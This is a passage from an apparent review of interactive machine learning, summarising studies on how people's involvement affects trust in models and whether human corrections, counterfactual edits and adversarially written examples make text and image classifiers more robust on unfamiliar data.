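| Took no part in training | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Took part in training | 4.2 | 4.8 |

The company would compare 4.8 with 4.0 and attribute the 0.8-point difference to involvement. In this example, only 0.2 points come from taking part. The other 0.6 come from the better filter, and the colleagues would have given those points even if someone had just handed them the trained version.

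Experiments with fixed models keep the quality the same for everyone, but people who give input see no benefit from their effort, which may itself put them off. A design that lets input change the model and also gives each trained model to a second person avoids this problem, but none of the experiments with CueFlik, the text classifiers or the diabetes model used it.

This design works best when there is a right answer, as with diabetes. A music recommender or a personal content filter learns one person's taste, so the same model works less well for a stranger. If its owner likes it more, part of the reason may be that it suits her better. For such systems, it may not be possible to separate the effect of involvement completely from the effect of improvement. A company that only wants satisfied customers may not need to, but the distinction is important to anyone who wants to know whether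 people would accept a hiring or parole system more readily after helping to train it, because nobody should tune such a system to the taste of the person teaching it.

The confusion can also hide a benefit of involvement. In most studies of involvement, researchers assume that the model gets better, but CueFlik's users often made good rules worse, and about one in six of the health workers with manual control failed to beat the original model. If taking part raises people's opinion of a model while their changes make it worse, the two effects may cancel out, and a researcher who looks only at the ratings will conclude that involvement makes no difference.

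Adjusting statistically for the model's accuracy would help only in part. People who care about a task probably train more carefully and also think better of the result, so a link between accuracy and trust need not be causal. In the diabetes study, the correlation between a model's final accuracy and its trainer's trust was only 0.21 with manual control and 0.05 with automated control, and neither was significant. People may not notice a gain of a few percentage points. If so, neither the improvement nor their involvement gave them much reason to change their minds.

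## Tests of people's corrections on unfamiliar data

Researchers have rarely tested real people's corrections on data that differ from the training data. More often, they use a program to simulate the person's corrections, or test the corrected model on new data from the same source.

### How removing a feature can help

Suppose a classifier has learned to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Most of the training reviews that mention a certain director praise her films, so the classifier gives her name a weight of +1.2. It gives the word "dull" a weight of −0.9. To classify a review, it adds up the weights of the words and turns the total into a probability that the review is favourable:

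probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A new review complains that the director's latest film is dull. The director's name adds 1.2 to the score and "dull" subtracts 0.9. If no other words count, the score is 0.3, which gives a 57% probability that the review is favourable. Without the name, the score is −0.9 and the probability falls to 29%, so the classifier correctly labels the review unfavourable.

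Correcting only the label does not identify the cause of the error. The algorithm could reduce the weight of the name, but it could also give "dull" a more negative weight and keep relying on the name. Marking the name as irrelevant removes this ambiguity.

The correction can lower accuracy on familiar reviews, where the director's name does predict praise. It helps only where the name no longer predicts praise, for example after the director has made a few bad films.

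Removing a feature can also be the wrong remedy. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk, because patients with asthma had received better care. A doctor would recognise this as dangerous, since pneumonia patients with asthma are at greater risk. If asthma were deleted from the model, it would treat these patients like everyone else, but the doctor would want it to treat them as more vulnerable.

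### A penalty for relying on the wrong things

In a neural network, a director's name does not have one weight that a person can delete, because many parts of the network process it together. Ross and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training process. A person marks parts of the input as irrelevant, and the algorithm then searches for the network with the smallest total loss:

loss = answers + λ₁ × reasons + λ₂ × size

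answers = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ

reasons = Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²

size = Σᵢ θᵢ²

The "answers" term measures how wrong the network's predictions are. y is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the probability the network gives that class for that example. The term is small when the network gives the right classes high probabilities.

The "reasons" term measures how much the network relies on things it should ignore. xₙⱼ is one part of example n, such as a pixel or a word. Aₙⱼ is 1 if a person has marked that part as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so unmarked parts add nothing to the term. The derivative ∂/∂xₙⱼ measures how much the log probabilities would change if that part changed slightly. Squaring it makes increases and decreases count equally.

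The "size" term adds up the squares of the network's adjustable numbers (θ). This discourages extreme values and is a common way to limit overfitting. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much weight the "reasons" and "size" terms get.

For the review of the dull film, the derivative for the director's name is 1.2 × (1 − 2 × 0.574) ≈ −0.18, and its square is about 0.032. The answers term is −log 0.426 ≈ 0.85. Setting λ₁ to about 27 would make the two count equally, and Ross and colleagues recommend a rough balance like this. Developers normally choose the setting that gives the highest accuracy on held-out data, but that method can fail if the held-out data contain the same spurious feature.

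To test the penalty, the researchers added a small grey square to a corner of each picture in a set of handwritten digits. In the training pictures, the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level as a network trained on pictures without squares.

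The penalty sometimes works with little marking. In a simpler test with small coloured pictures, the researchers had to mark about 1,000 examples to make a network switch from one rule to another. When every training batch included some marked examples, 50 were enough, and one person could mark that many in an afternoon.

No users took part in these tests. The researchers had added the grey squares themselves, so they knew exactly where the squares were. The results are good evidence that the penalty works when the marks are correct, but a person with a real dataset would first have to discover that something was wrong with it.

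The benefit of a correction also depends on the algorithm that uses it. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) compares a new way of training on given reasons with a penalty on gradients, which are derivatives like the one in the formula. The new method did better on all three datasets, all of which had strong spurious correlations.

### Simulated users

Explanatory interactive learning uses corrections of this kind in a repeated loop, which Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) divide into two steps in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*. In the first step, a debugging session, the program shows a user several predictions, each with an explanation, such as the region of an X-ray that most influenced the result. The user marks anything the model should not have relied on. In the second step, the program uses these marks to update the model, and then the loop starts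 again.

Teso and Kersting (2019) developed an early version called CAIPI, which turns each correction into new training examples. For example, if a user marks the director's name as irrelevant, such a program could copy the review, replace the name with others, and keep the label "unfavourable". The name no longer predicts the label in those examples.

Much of the research on explanatory interactive learning simulates the user, including that of Teso and Kersting and of Schramowski and colleagues (2020). If the researchers planted the spurious feature, a program can look up the right correction for every example. Simulation is inexpensive, easy to repeat, and lets researchers compare many algorithms under the same conditions. But a simulated user never gets tired or overlooks a problem, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what people would achieve.

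In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use a teacher's judgments of altered pictures to correct a classifier for blond hair. The training photographs included few blond men, so the classifier partly relied on whether a face looked male or female. The program alters a photograph of a blond woman until the classifier no longer labels it blond. If the altered picture shows a blond man, the teacher rejects the change, and the picture is added to the training data with the label "blond".

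This method seems well suited to non-experts because the teacher only has to judge whether the hair is still blond, and nobody needs to know in advance what the spurious feature is. It outperformed the competing methods on five datasets, including microscope images of tissue.

However, Bender and colleagues ran most of their tests with an "oracle teacher", a second model trained on data without the spurious feature. A company that had such a model could use it instead of correcting the first one. Bender and colleagues chose artificial teachers partly because it is impractical for people to judge thousands of images for a large experiment, which also limits how far people could use the method themselves.

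Some evidence suggests that real people can give reasonably good feedback. Pesenti and colleagues adapted the face-detection task of Honeycutt and colleagues for two experiments with 713 people. Each photograph had a blurred face and a box that supposedly marked the region that had led a classifier to detect the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, 359 people each reviewed 40 photographs, 60% of which had the box in the right place.

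The researchers tested whether the order of the errors distorted people's feedback. The order had only small, inconsistent effects on the quality of the corrections, which was generally satisfactory. When accuracy rose or fell within a session, the order slightly affected how much people agreed with the classifier but not their trust ratings.

These results remove one worry about real users, but the classifier was fictitious, so nobody could check whether the corrections would have improved it. Also, nearly everyone can recognise a face, but most people lack the knowledge to tell that a mark on an X-ray comes from the scanner and not the patient.

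### Crowd workers who switched off misleading features

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) ran the most direct test of real people's corrections on unfamiliar data, in *FIND*. They trained small neural networks to classify texts. Each network learned 30 hidden features that responded to particular short phrases. FIND shows each feature as a word cloud of the phrases that activate it most strongly, with larger type for stronger activation.

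For each cloud, ten workers on Mechanical Turk chose the class that it fitted best, or answered that it could be either. If the majority did not choose the class that the network used the feature for, the researchers switched the feature off. In simplified form, the network's score for a class is

score = b + w₁q₁f₁ + w₂q₂f₂ + … + w₃₀q₃₀f₃₀

Each f is the strength of a feature in the text, each w is its weight for the class, and b is a constant. Every q starts at 1, and switching a feature off changes its q to 0. The researchers then retrained the remaining weights on the original training data.

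A preliminary study tested whether people could judge features from word clouds. Workers rated the word clouds of networks trained on 500 restaurant reviews. Switching off the ten worst-rated features raised average accuracy from 72.0% to 74.2%, while switching off the ten best-rated lowered it to 66.0%. The workers could therefore tell useful features from poor ones. In a similar test with four types of product, however, even the ten worst-rated features were slightly useful, and accuracy fell from 82.5% to 81.7% without them.

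For the main test, the researchers trained the networks to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in a collection of online discussions from the 1990s. This collection is known for accidental clues, such as the names of people who often wrote in one of the groups. The researchers tested the networks on other posts from the collection and on web pages about the same two subjects. They also trained networks to recognise favourable reviews of clothes and tested them on reviews of other products.

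| Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion posts | Other posts | Macro F1 | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Discussion posts | Web pages | Macro F1 | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothes reviews | Other clothes reviews | Accuracy | 86.2% | 85.6% |
| Clothes reviews | Music reviews | Accuracy | 68.7% | 69.7% |
| Clothes reviews | Reviews of mixed products | Accuracy | 79.2% | 79.7% |

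Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes. It rose by almost 7 points on web pages and fell by 2.5 on familiar posts. The model became more robust, as the gap between its scores on familiar posts and web pages shrank from 12.2 points to 2.9.

The word clouds make the cause fairly clear. Many of the features for atheism responded to names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider, which don't help classify web pages by other people. On average, workers chose about 14 of the 30 features for the researchers to switch off. The networks then relied more on words such as "atheists" and "science", and their F1 score for atheism rose by about 15 points.

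The clothes reviews had no equally obvious fault, and the improvement was much smaller. Workers rejected six features, including one that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear when a parent praises a gift. The gains of a point or less on music and mixed products were statistically significant but would matter little in practice. People's corrections seem to help most when the training data contain a strong clue that is plainly wrong, and a developer may not know in advance whether the data contain one.

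This success does not quite fit the definition of interactive machine learning. The workers judged each feature without seeing how the network changed, and the researchers applied all the workers' decisions at once. Taking the majority view of ten people also removed many individual mistakes. A person correcting her own classifier alone would not have that protection, though she might know the subject better.

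The approach also becomes harder with larger models, because a person can judge 30 word clouds in one sitting but not thousands. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that BERT-base, a language model from 2018, has 768 features just before its final layer, and current models are far larger.

### When sensible judgements make a model worse

A gender stereotype can also act as a spurious feature. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested whether crowd workers could reduce the errors that stereotypes cause. They measured the difference between men and women with

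difference = |E − E(men)| + |E − E(women)|

where E is an error rate over all texts, and E(men) and E(women) are the rates for texts that mention men or women. They calculated this separately for false positives and false negatives.

Rejecting features reduced gender bias in networks that classified people as surgeons or nurses from short biographies. The networks had often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. After workers rejected about 11 features, the difference in false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149, and that in false positives from 0.250 to 0.163. Macro F1 fell only slightly, from 0.950 to 0.934.

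The same procedure increased bias in networks that detected abusive messages. These networks tended to classify harmless messages about women as abusive, and after workers rejected 12 features, the difference in false positives rose from 0.232 to 0.303. Workers kept some features that responded to phrases like "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women, because they reasonably considered them relevant to abuse. With other features gone, the networks may have relied on these even more.

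One person then applied a stricter rule and rejected every feature that involved a gendered word, even if it also detected abuse. That reduced the difference in false positives to 0.205, but macro F1 fell from 0.783 to 0.743. Selecting among the existing features could not have separated abuse from references to women, because the network had combined them. People can remove a spurious feature without losing useful ones only if the model represents them separately.

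### Chasing a score one word at a time

People may also do worse when they watch a model's score and change one thing at a time. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) gave each of 25 people a film-review classifier trained on 400 reviews. The participants all had some training or experience in machine learning, and each chose which of 56 words to keep and which to remove.

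For every word, the program showed the classifier's F1 score with and without that word. It calculated these scores on a development set of 100 other reviews. After each decision, the program retrained the classifier and moved on to the next word. The researchers then tested the first and last versions of the classifier on 2,500 reviews that had not been used in the process.

| | F1 on the 100 development reviews | F1 on the 2,500 test reviews |
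|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.767 | 0.774 |
| After | 0.807 | 0.763 |

Users gained four points on the development reviews. On the test, their score fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.23). With only 100 development reviews, a change in how one review is classified can move the score by about a point, so a useful word can look harmful by chance. A user who makes 56 decisions while looking at the same reviews can make many such mistakes, each of which looks like progress.

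A word's emotional charge influenced participants' decisions about three times as much as the change in F1 score did. In a separate experiment with invented scores, 100 crowd workers weighed the two factors in almost the same way as the participants had. This suggests that non-experts would run into similar problems, although the crowd workers did not change a real classifier.

Wu and colleagues then simulated users in 97,200 runs that varied the data, the algorithm and the way of choosing features. They found no reliable gain on average. Removing or replacing features helped slightly when a classifier had only 500 labelled examples and hurt slightly when it had 5,000. The researchers suggest that labelling more data might be a better use of people's time.

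These results don't necessarily conflict with FIND's success, because the two tests measured different things. Wu and colleagues took their test reviews from the same source as the training reviews, so they tested for overfitting, not for performance on unfamiliar data. FIND's networks also got slightly worse on familiar posts. Removing a famous actor's name from the film classifier might have lowered its score on these reviews and raised it on book reviews, but Wu and colleagues' test could not have detected the gain.

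The tasks also differed. Wu and colleagues chose the 56 words that best separated good reviews from bad ones, and participants removed about half of them, though most were probably useful. FIND's workers saw groups of phrases, had no score to try to raise, and worked on data with a known fault. Wu and colleagues say they do not claim that interactive machine learning fails, and they recommend that designers give users a fuller picture of the model before asking for changes.

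### Counting the same evidence twice

A program can also overfit because people repeat back what it has shown them. Suppose it wants to estimate how strongly the word "sturdy" affects a product's rating. Before seeing any data, it assumes an effect of 0, with a precision of 1. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a higher precision means more certainty. The training data suggest an effect of 0.8, with a precision of 4. The program combines the two in proportion to their precision:

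estimate = (1 × 0 + 4 × 0.8) / (1 + 4) = 0.64

variance = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20

The program then shows a user the 0.8 from the data and asks for her opinion. She has no strong view and answers 0.8. If the program treats her answer as new evidence of equal precision, it gets

estimate = (1 × 0 + 4 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.8) / (1 + 4 + 4) ≈ 0.71

variance = 1 / (1 + 4 + 4) ≈ 0.11

The estimate has moved closer to the training data and its certainty has almost doubled, although nobody has added any information. The added certainty may rest on a value, 0.8, that arose by chance in a small dataset.

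Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, tested a way to prevent overfitting. Their program predicted the star ratings of kitchen products from the words in reviews. Overfitting was likely because the program had only 500 training reviews for 824 possible keywords. University students and researchers used sliders to estimate the probability that each of 70 keywords was relevant.

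Every slider started at zero for 23 people and at the program's own estimate for another 22. The answers of the people who saw the estimates correlated more closely with those estimates, at 0.46 on average compared with 0.33 for the other group.

To separate people's own knowledge from the echo, the program compares two sets of odds, where odds are p / (1 − p):

new evidence = person's odds / program's odds

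For the word "best", the program's estimate was 0.89, and people who saw that estimate answered 0.90 on average. Their odds are 9 and the program's are about 8.1, a ratio of 1.1, so their answer adds almost nothing. For "recommend", the program's estimate was only 0.16, but people answered 0.74. The ratio of about 15 is strong evidence that people knew something the program had not learned from its training data.

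| | Average squared error on new reviews |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.835 |
| Feedback from people who did not see the estimates | 1.749 |
| Feedback from people who saw them | 1.744 |
| The same feedback after removing the echo | 1.705 |

People's feedback reduced the error by about 5%, even though the program counted some evidence twice. Correcting the double counting brought the total reduction to 7% and improved the predictions for all 22 people who had seen the estimates.

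The method assumes that people combine what they know with what they see perfectly rationally. If someone ignores the program's estimate and reaches the same answer independently, her agreement is real evidence, but the method discards most of it. This may have happened with "best", which people who had not seen the estimate still rated at 0.80. The correction helped anyway, probably because people repeated the program's estimate often enough that discounting their agreement did more good than harm.

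The new reviews came from the same source as the training reviews, so this experiment also measured overfitting, not performance on shifted data. The risk could be greater on shifted data, because a user who repeats a spurious pattern makes the program more confident in it, and the pattern will fail elsewhere. Daee and colleagues also warn that a separate validation set offers little protection if users keep adjusting the model to improve its results on it, because the set then works like more training data.

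### Photographs taken by crowd workers

People can also affect robustness through the examples they provide. A model trained on images of a cereal box in different rooms, from different sides and in different light is more likely to recognise it in an unfamiliar place.

In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (2020), Hong, Lee and colleagues asked 100 crowd workers to train an object recogniser on their phones. Each person chose three similar objects, such as three spice jars, and took 30 photographs of each. The researchers used the photographs to retrain the last layer of a network already trained on a large collection of images. They asked participants to make the recogniser work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone" and promised a bonus for passing a robustness test.

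Most people understood that variety was important, but few applied the idea fully:

| What people varied in their first training photographs | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Distance from the object | 65 |
| Viewpoint | 63 |
| Location | 39 |
| Lighting | 19 |
| All four | 11 |
| Nothing | 23 |

Five of the 23 people who varied nothing said they had tried to be consistent. One said the photographs needed to look similar. Of the 77 who varied something, 47 treated their three objects differently, for instance by photographing one jar from several sides and another only from the front. The recogniser might then learn a spurious feature by connecting a certain background or angle with one of the jars. Many people also assumed that the recogniser could read the labels.

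Participants then tested their recognisers with 15 new photographs, and 30 participants did not vary these photographs at all. After seeing the results, everyone trained a recogniser again from scratch. Practice made no measurable difference, with an average F1 score of 0.746 the first time and 0.749 the second. The only significant change in the training photographs was for the worse, as fewer people varied the background the second time. Hong and colleagues suspect that participants were trying to make the training and test photographs match.

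These scores don't measure how well the recognisers would have worked elsewhere. Each person tested on their own photographs, and a recogniser trained and tested on photographs taken at the same kitchen table may score well without being robust. Participants had chosen different objects, so the researchers could not give everyone the same test, and the promised robustness test only checked that the photographs were acceptable. The study would have been stronger if the researchers had asked each participant to take a last set of photographs in another room, or had asked someone else to photograph the same objects.

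The participants' own tests may have given them false confidence. Twenty-two people said they would change nothing in a second attempt, and their recognisers had an average F1 score of 0.981 on their own photographs. Some of these recognisers may have been excellent, but people who had tested theirs only under easy conditions could not have known that.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports that people tend to assume their feedback always helps. In an online study, it compares four ways of using side-by-side demonstrations to show users how an agent's behaviour changed after their feedback. Demonstrations chosen to highlight the differences helped people judge more accurately whether the agent had improved and better calibrate their trust. They also led to agents that generalised better. Unlike a single score on familiar photographs, a similar display could have shown Hong and colleagues'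 participants where a new recogniser failed and the old one had not.

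## Tests of training examples that people write to expose errors

People can also make a model more robust by writing training examples that counter its reliance on spurious features. Researchers have tested two such methods with crowd workers. In counterfactual editing, a worker makes the smallest change to a text that reverses its label. In adversarial data collection, a worker tries to write an example that the current model gets wrong. Unlike removing features from an existing model, neither method requires the worker to know which features the model relies on.

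### Edited film reviews

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers on Mechanical Turk to turn unfavourable film reviews into favourable ones, and vice versa, changing only what was necessary. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a description of a scene from a sports film and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

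This should weaken spurious features because a word that nobody edits ends up equally common under both labels. Suppose that "horror" appears in 70 unfavourable reviews and 30 favourable ones, out of equal numbers of each. A naive Bayes classifier then treats it as a sign of an unfavourable review, with a ratio of

r = 70 / 30 ≈ 2.3

Editing produces 70 new favourable reviews and 30 new unfavourable ones. If the editors leave "horror" in place, the combined data give

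r = (70 + 30) / (30 + 70) = 1

and the word no longer counts either way. Simple classifiers had in fact relied on "horror" and "romantic", and both words stopped predicting the label in the combined data.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained each kind of model twice on about 3,400 reviews, once with original reviews only and once with 1,700 originals and their edited versions. The table shows the accuracy of a simple linear classifier and of BERT:

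| Tested on | Linear, originals only | Linear, with edits | BERT, originals only | BERT, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1% | 83.7% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 54.3% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon product reviews | 74.7% | 77.1% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 61.2% | 66.5% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8% | 87.6% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The large improvement on edited reviews is the least informative result, because those models had trained on the same kind of edit. The last three rows, which show results on three outside sources, are better evidence of robustness. Training on edited data gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of model and these three sources. BERT's accuracy fell by 1.7 points on familiar reviews but rose by 3.6 to 5.1 points on the outside sources, with no more training examples.

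A follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), tested whether the editors had picked words that matter. According to Joshi and He's later summary, adding noise to the edited passages reduced the models' performance more than adding it elsewhere.

### Why the same method failed on sentence inference

The task in sentence inference is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had also collected edits for this task. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) used them to train RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on more text. The paper compared three training sets: 8,300 sentence pairs that included the edits, 8,300 unedited pairs, and only the original versions of the 1,700 pairs that workers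 had edited.

Training on the edited set gave better results on pairs from other kinds of text than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on the unedited set of the same size. Writing a new example takes workers about as long as editing one, so Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in paying for edits as training data. The language in the edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the unedited set.

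One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to a sentence, which leaves its meaning unchanged. Models trained with the edits did worse on this test than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Workers often create a contradiction by inserting a word such as "not", and a model can learn to treat that word as proof of a contradiction.

Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that editing can remove useful features along with spurious ones, because it marks only the changed words as relevant to the label. For example, if a statement says that two children are eating something, a worker can reverse its label by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears under both labels, just like "horror" in the film reviews, so a simple classifier gives it no weight and misses the contradiction when another sentence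 says "three children".

Joshi and He tested this by sorting the edits into types. Models trained only on examples with inserted words were right on 55% of the pairs in which workers changed a negation, compared with 69% for models trained on unedited pairs. Training on more types of edit, without adding examples, raised accuracy on outside data. Edited data worked better than unedited data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples, probably because larger unedited sets already covered more of the features that matter.

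The benefit also depended on the model. Edits in a small training set lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on outside data from 73.8% to 70.0%. BERT's accuracy went from 59.7% to 60.2%, a change within the variation between runs. A model that has already learned a lot about language benefits less from edits and can still learn their biases.

Film reviews may suit the method better because they are long and workers can change the opinion in many places. Two workers who edited the same review agreed on only about a quarter of their changes, so the edits together probably covered many ways of expressing praise or criticism.

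### Questions that beat the model

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) showed workers a short passage and asked them to write questions that a model would answer wrongly. One passage mentions that Louisiana has a bounty programme to control the nutria, a non-native rodent. A model could answer "Which state has a bounty programme for the nutria?" by finding the sentence with the same words. An invented question such as "Where can hunters earn money by killing a foreign pest?" shares almost no words with the passage. If the model gets it wrong, the question becomes training data, and a model trained on it may rely less on matching words.

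Bartolo and colleagues counted a win for the model if its answer shared enough words with the worker's to give an F1 score above 40%. If the worker's answer is "New York" and the model's is "New York City", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 80% and the worker has to try again. Workers beat RoBERTa in 44% of their attempts.

The workers' questions did move away from word matching. The longest phrase that a question shared with its passage averaged two words in the questions that beat RoBERTa, compared with three in an older dataset that workers had written without a model. Models trained on adversarial questions also did well on ordinary ones, though less well when workers had written the adversarial questions against a stronger model. But the ordinary questions came from an earlier project, so differences between the two groups of workers could have affected the comparison.

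### A randomised comparison

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 741 workers to three groups. One group tried to write questions that BERT would answer incorrectly, another did the same with a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and workers wrote five questions per passage. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage, and workers in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong, which could double their pay.

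The researchers also separated the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. Suppose two of a worker's five questions about a passage fooled BERT. One training set included those two, a second included two of the five chosen at random, and a third included two questions about the same passage from the group that worked without a model. The three sets therefore had the same passages and the same number of questions, about 11,300 each.

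The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set. The first and last columns are averages over several test sets. DROP is listed separately because its makers also asked workers to beat a model, though it was not part of Bartolo and colleagues' work.

| Training questions | Bartolo and colleagues' three adversarial sets | DROP | Eleven other outside sets |
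|---|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 24.3% | 24.4% | 45.7% |
| Written to fool BERT, random selection | 33.5% | 38.1% | 43.0% |
| Written to fool BERT, successes only | 32.8% | 34.1% | 38.3% |

Training on adversarial questions generally improved results on adversarial tests but worsened them on almost all others. Training on ordinary questions worked better than training on successful adversarial ones on all eleven of the other test sets, which included news stories, textbooks and biomedical texts. BERT also did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of the twelve outside sets, counting DROP. However, ELECTRA did no better on adversarial tests after training on questions that workers had written to fool it.

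Developers would usually add adversarial questions to existing training data. RoBERTa trained on 23,100 existing questions averaged 47.4% on the eleven sets. Adding ordinary questions raised this to 48.4%, while adding the random selection of adversarial questions left it almost unchanged at 47.1%. Adding only the adversarial questions that exposed an error lowered it to 42.1%. This suggests that a company could make its model worse for other users by adding only user-reported failures to its training data.

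The mix of question types may explain the harm. BERT was probably good at finding dates and people, and workers seem to have noticed. In the ordinary test set, 148 questions began with "when", compared with 50 in an equally large set of successful adversarial questions. Training on the adversarial set therefore gives a model few examples of an easy but common type of question. Workers' mistakes may also have contributed, because a question counts as a success if the worker's own answer is wrong. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, so some of these mistakes probably remained.

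### Twenty rounds instead of one

Workers in the randomised study wrote all their questions against models that did not change. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether results improve when the model keeps learning from the workers' examples. They returned to sentence inference and used only ten paragraphs, so that a model could improve quickly. Three groups of workers each wrote 550 statements a round for 20 rounds. The first group wrote without a model, the second faced the same model throughout, and the third faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round, roughly once a day.

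One paragraph was about Michael Faraday. In the last round, a worker fooled the retrained model with the true statement "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", while a worker without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret.

Researchers then wrote about 1,000 test statements on the same ten paragraphs, without trying to fool a model. During the first four rounds, ordinary examples, which workers wrote without a model, produced the most accurate models. After 20 rounds, the examples written with the retrained model produced the best results, with 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than ordinary examples, which implies about 79% accuracy for ordinary examples. Their lead over the examples written with the unchanging model was smaller but also significant. People scored 93.2%. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues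 found a small number of them better value than many ordinary ones.

Repetition probably helps because a trick stops working once the model has learned it. In a single round, workers can keep earning bonuses from the same weakness, which skews the data toward it. If the model improves overnight, they have to find a different weakness the next day, so the rounds together cover more of the task. Consistent with this explanation, the examples written against the retrained model had the most varied wording, and their grammar became more complex over time, while the other two groups' did not.

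The gain did not extend to two outside datasets, where all three final models performed about as well as the model they had started from. The test written by researchers was only a mild shift, with new writers but the same paragraphs. Twenty rounds therefore made the model better at its own ten paragraphs but no more robust. The randomised study used thousands of passages and an entirely different task, so the two experiments do not show whether 20 rounds would have removed the harm it found.

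### Current language models

These experiments used models much weaker than today's best. There is still little evidence about newer models, and *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that researchers have done little research on counterfactual examples as training data for large language models.

*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) provides the closest recent evidence. It found that further training on sentence inference raised large language models' accuracy on familiar data but greatly lowered it on unfamiliar data. Choosing more complex training examples improved performance on difficult tests with unfamiliar data. The large models were also much more robust than BERT-type models, so people's examples have less to repair and a careless addition does more harm.

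Language models can now write the edits themselves, and crowd workers' edits no longer have a clear advantage. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, let a model make larger changes than the smallest possible edit, and in some settings its examples were more useful than those people had written. In *CREST* (2023), a small number of checked machine edits helped more on outside reviews than human ones, but adding many more began to lower accuracy. Results from 2026 are also mixed:

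- In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), checked machine edits raised accuracy on edited test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%, but on the ordinary test only from 87.2% to 88.4%. The first test favours a model trained on edits.
- *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) used human-written edits as the test. Training on machine edits lowered accuracy on English sentence inference and raised it in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Existing models usually have less training text in those languages, so edits may have had more to add.

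Adversarial examples also become less useful over time, though more slowly as training data than as tests. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, warn that a set of questions can stop being difficult as models improve. Bartolo and colleagues nevertheless found that RoBERTa learned almost as much from questions that a much weaker model got wrong as from questions that RoBERTa itself got wrong.

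### How far paid writers resemble end users

The crowd workers were mostly non-experts in the relevant sense, and those who tried to make a model err saw its answer immediately. They otherwise had little in common with someone training a model for her own use. They had passed screening, followed detailed instructions and earned money for finding errors. Other workers often checked their examples, and researchers combined the work of a hundred or more people. The model changed once a day or not at all, so a worker could not see how her own example had affected it.

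Unlike paid writers, end users know what they want the model to do and which situations it will be used in. A nurse might write the cases that matter on her ward, while a crowd worker looks for any case that earns a bonus. In *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024), people labelled edited examples according to their own definitions of a category, and these labels helped the model start learning when real examples were missing. Participants disagreed about how to label emotions, so pooling their labels would have blurred the individual definitions they were trying to teach.

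The amount of work is a bigger obstacle. Workers needed about five minutes to edit a film review, so editing 1,700 takes around 140 hours. One person might manage 50 in an afternoon. Edits have helped most when training data are scarce, which suits such a user, although none of these studies tested a set that small. Adversarial examples look less promising for such a user. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, ordinary examples still worked better after each group had written 2,200 statements, more than most people would write for a model of their own.

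## Field trials and systems in public use

People who use a system at work have more reason to care about it than crowd workers do, because they live with its mistakes for months. They can also often ignore it or return to their old way of working. Field evidence can therefore capture behaviour that a 20-minute experiment cannot. But companies rarely withhold a training feature from a random group of users, so there is often no comparison group for the people who train the system. Usage figures also don't separate acceptance from robustness. If a law firm stops using a contract tool after six months, its lawyers may have disliked it from the start, or the tool may have begun to fail when a new client sent unfamiliar contracts.

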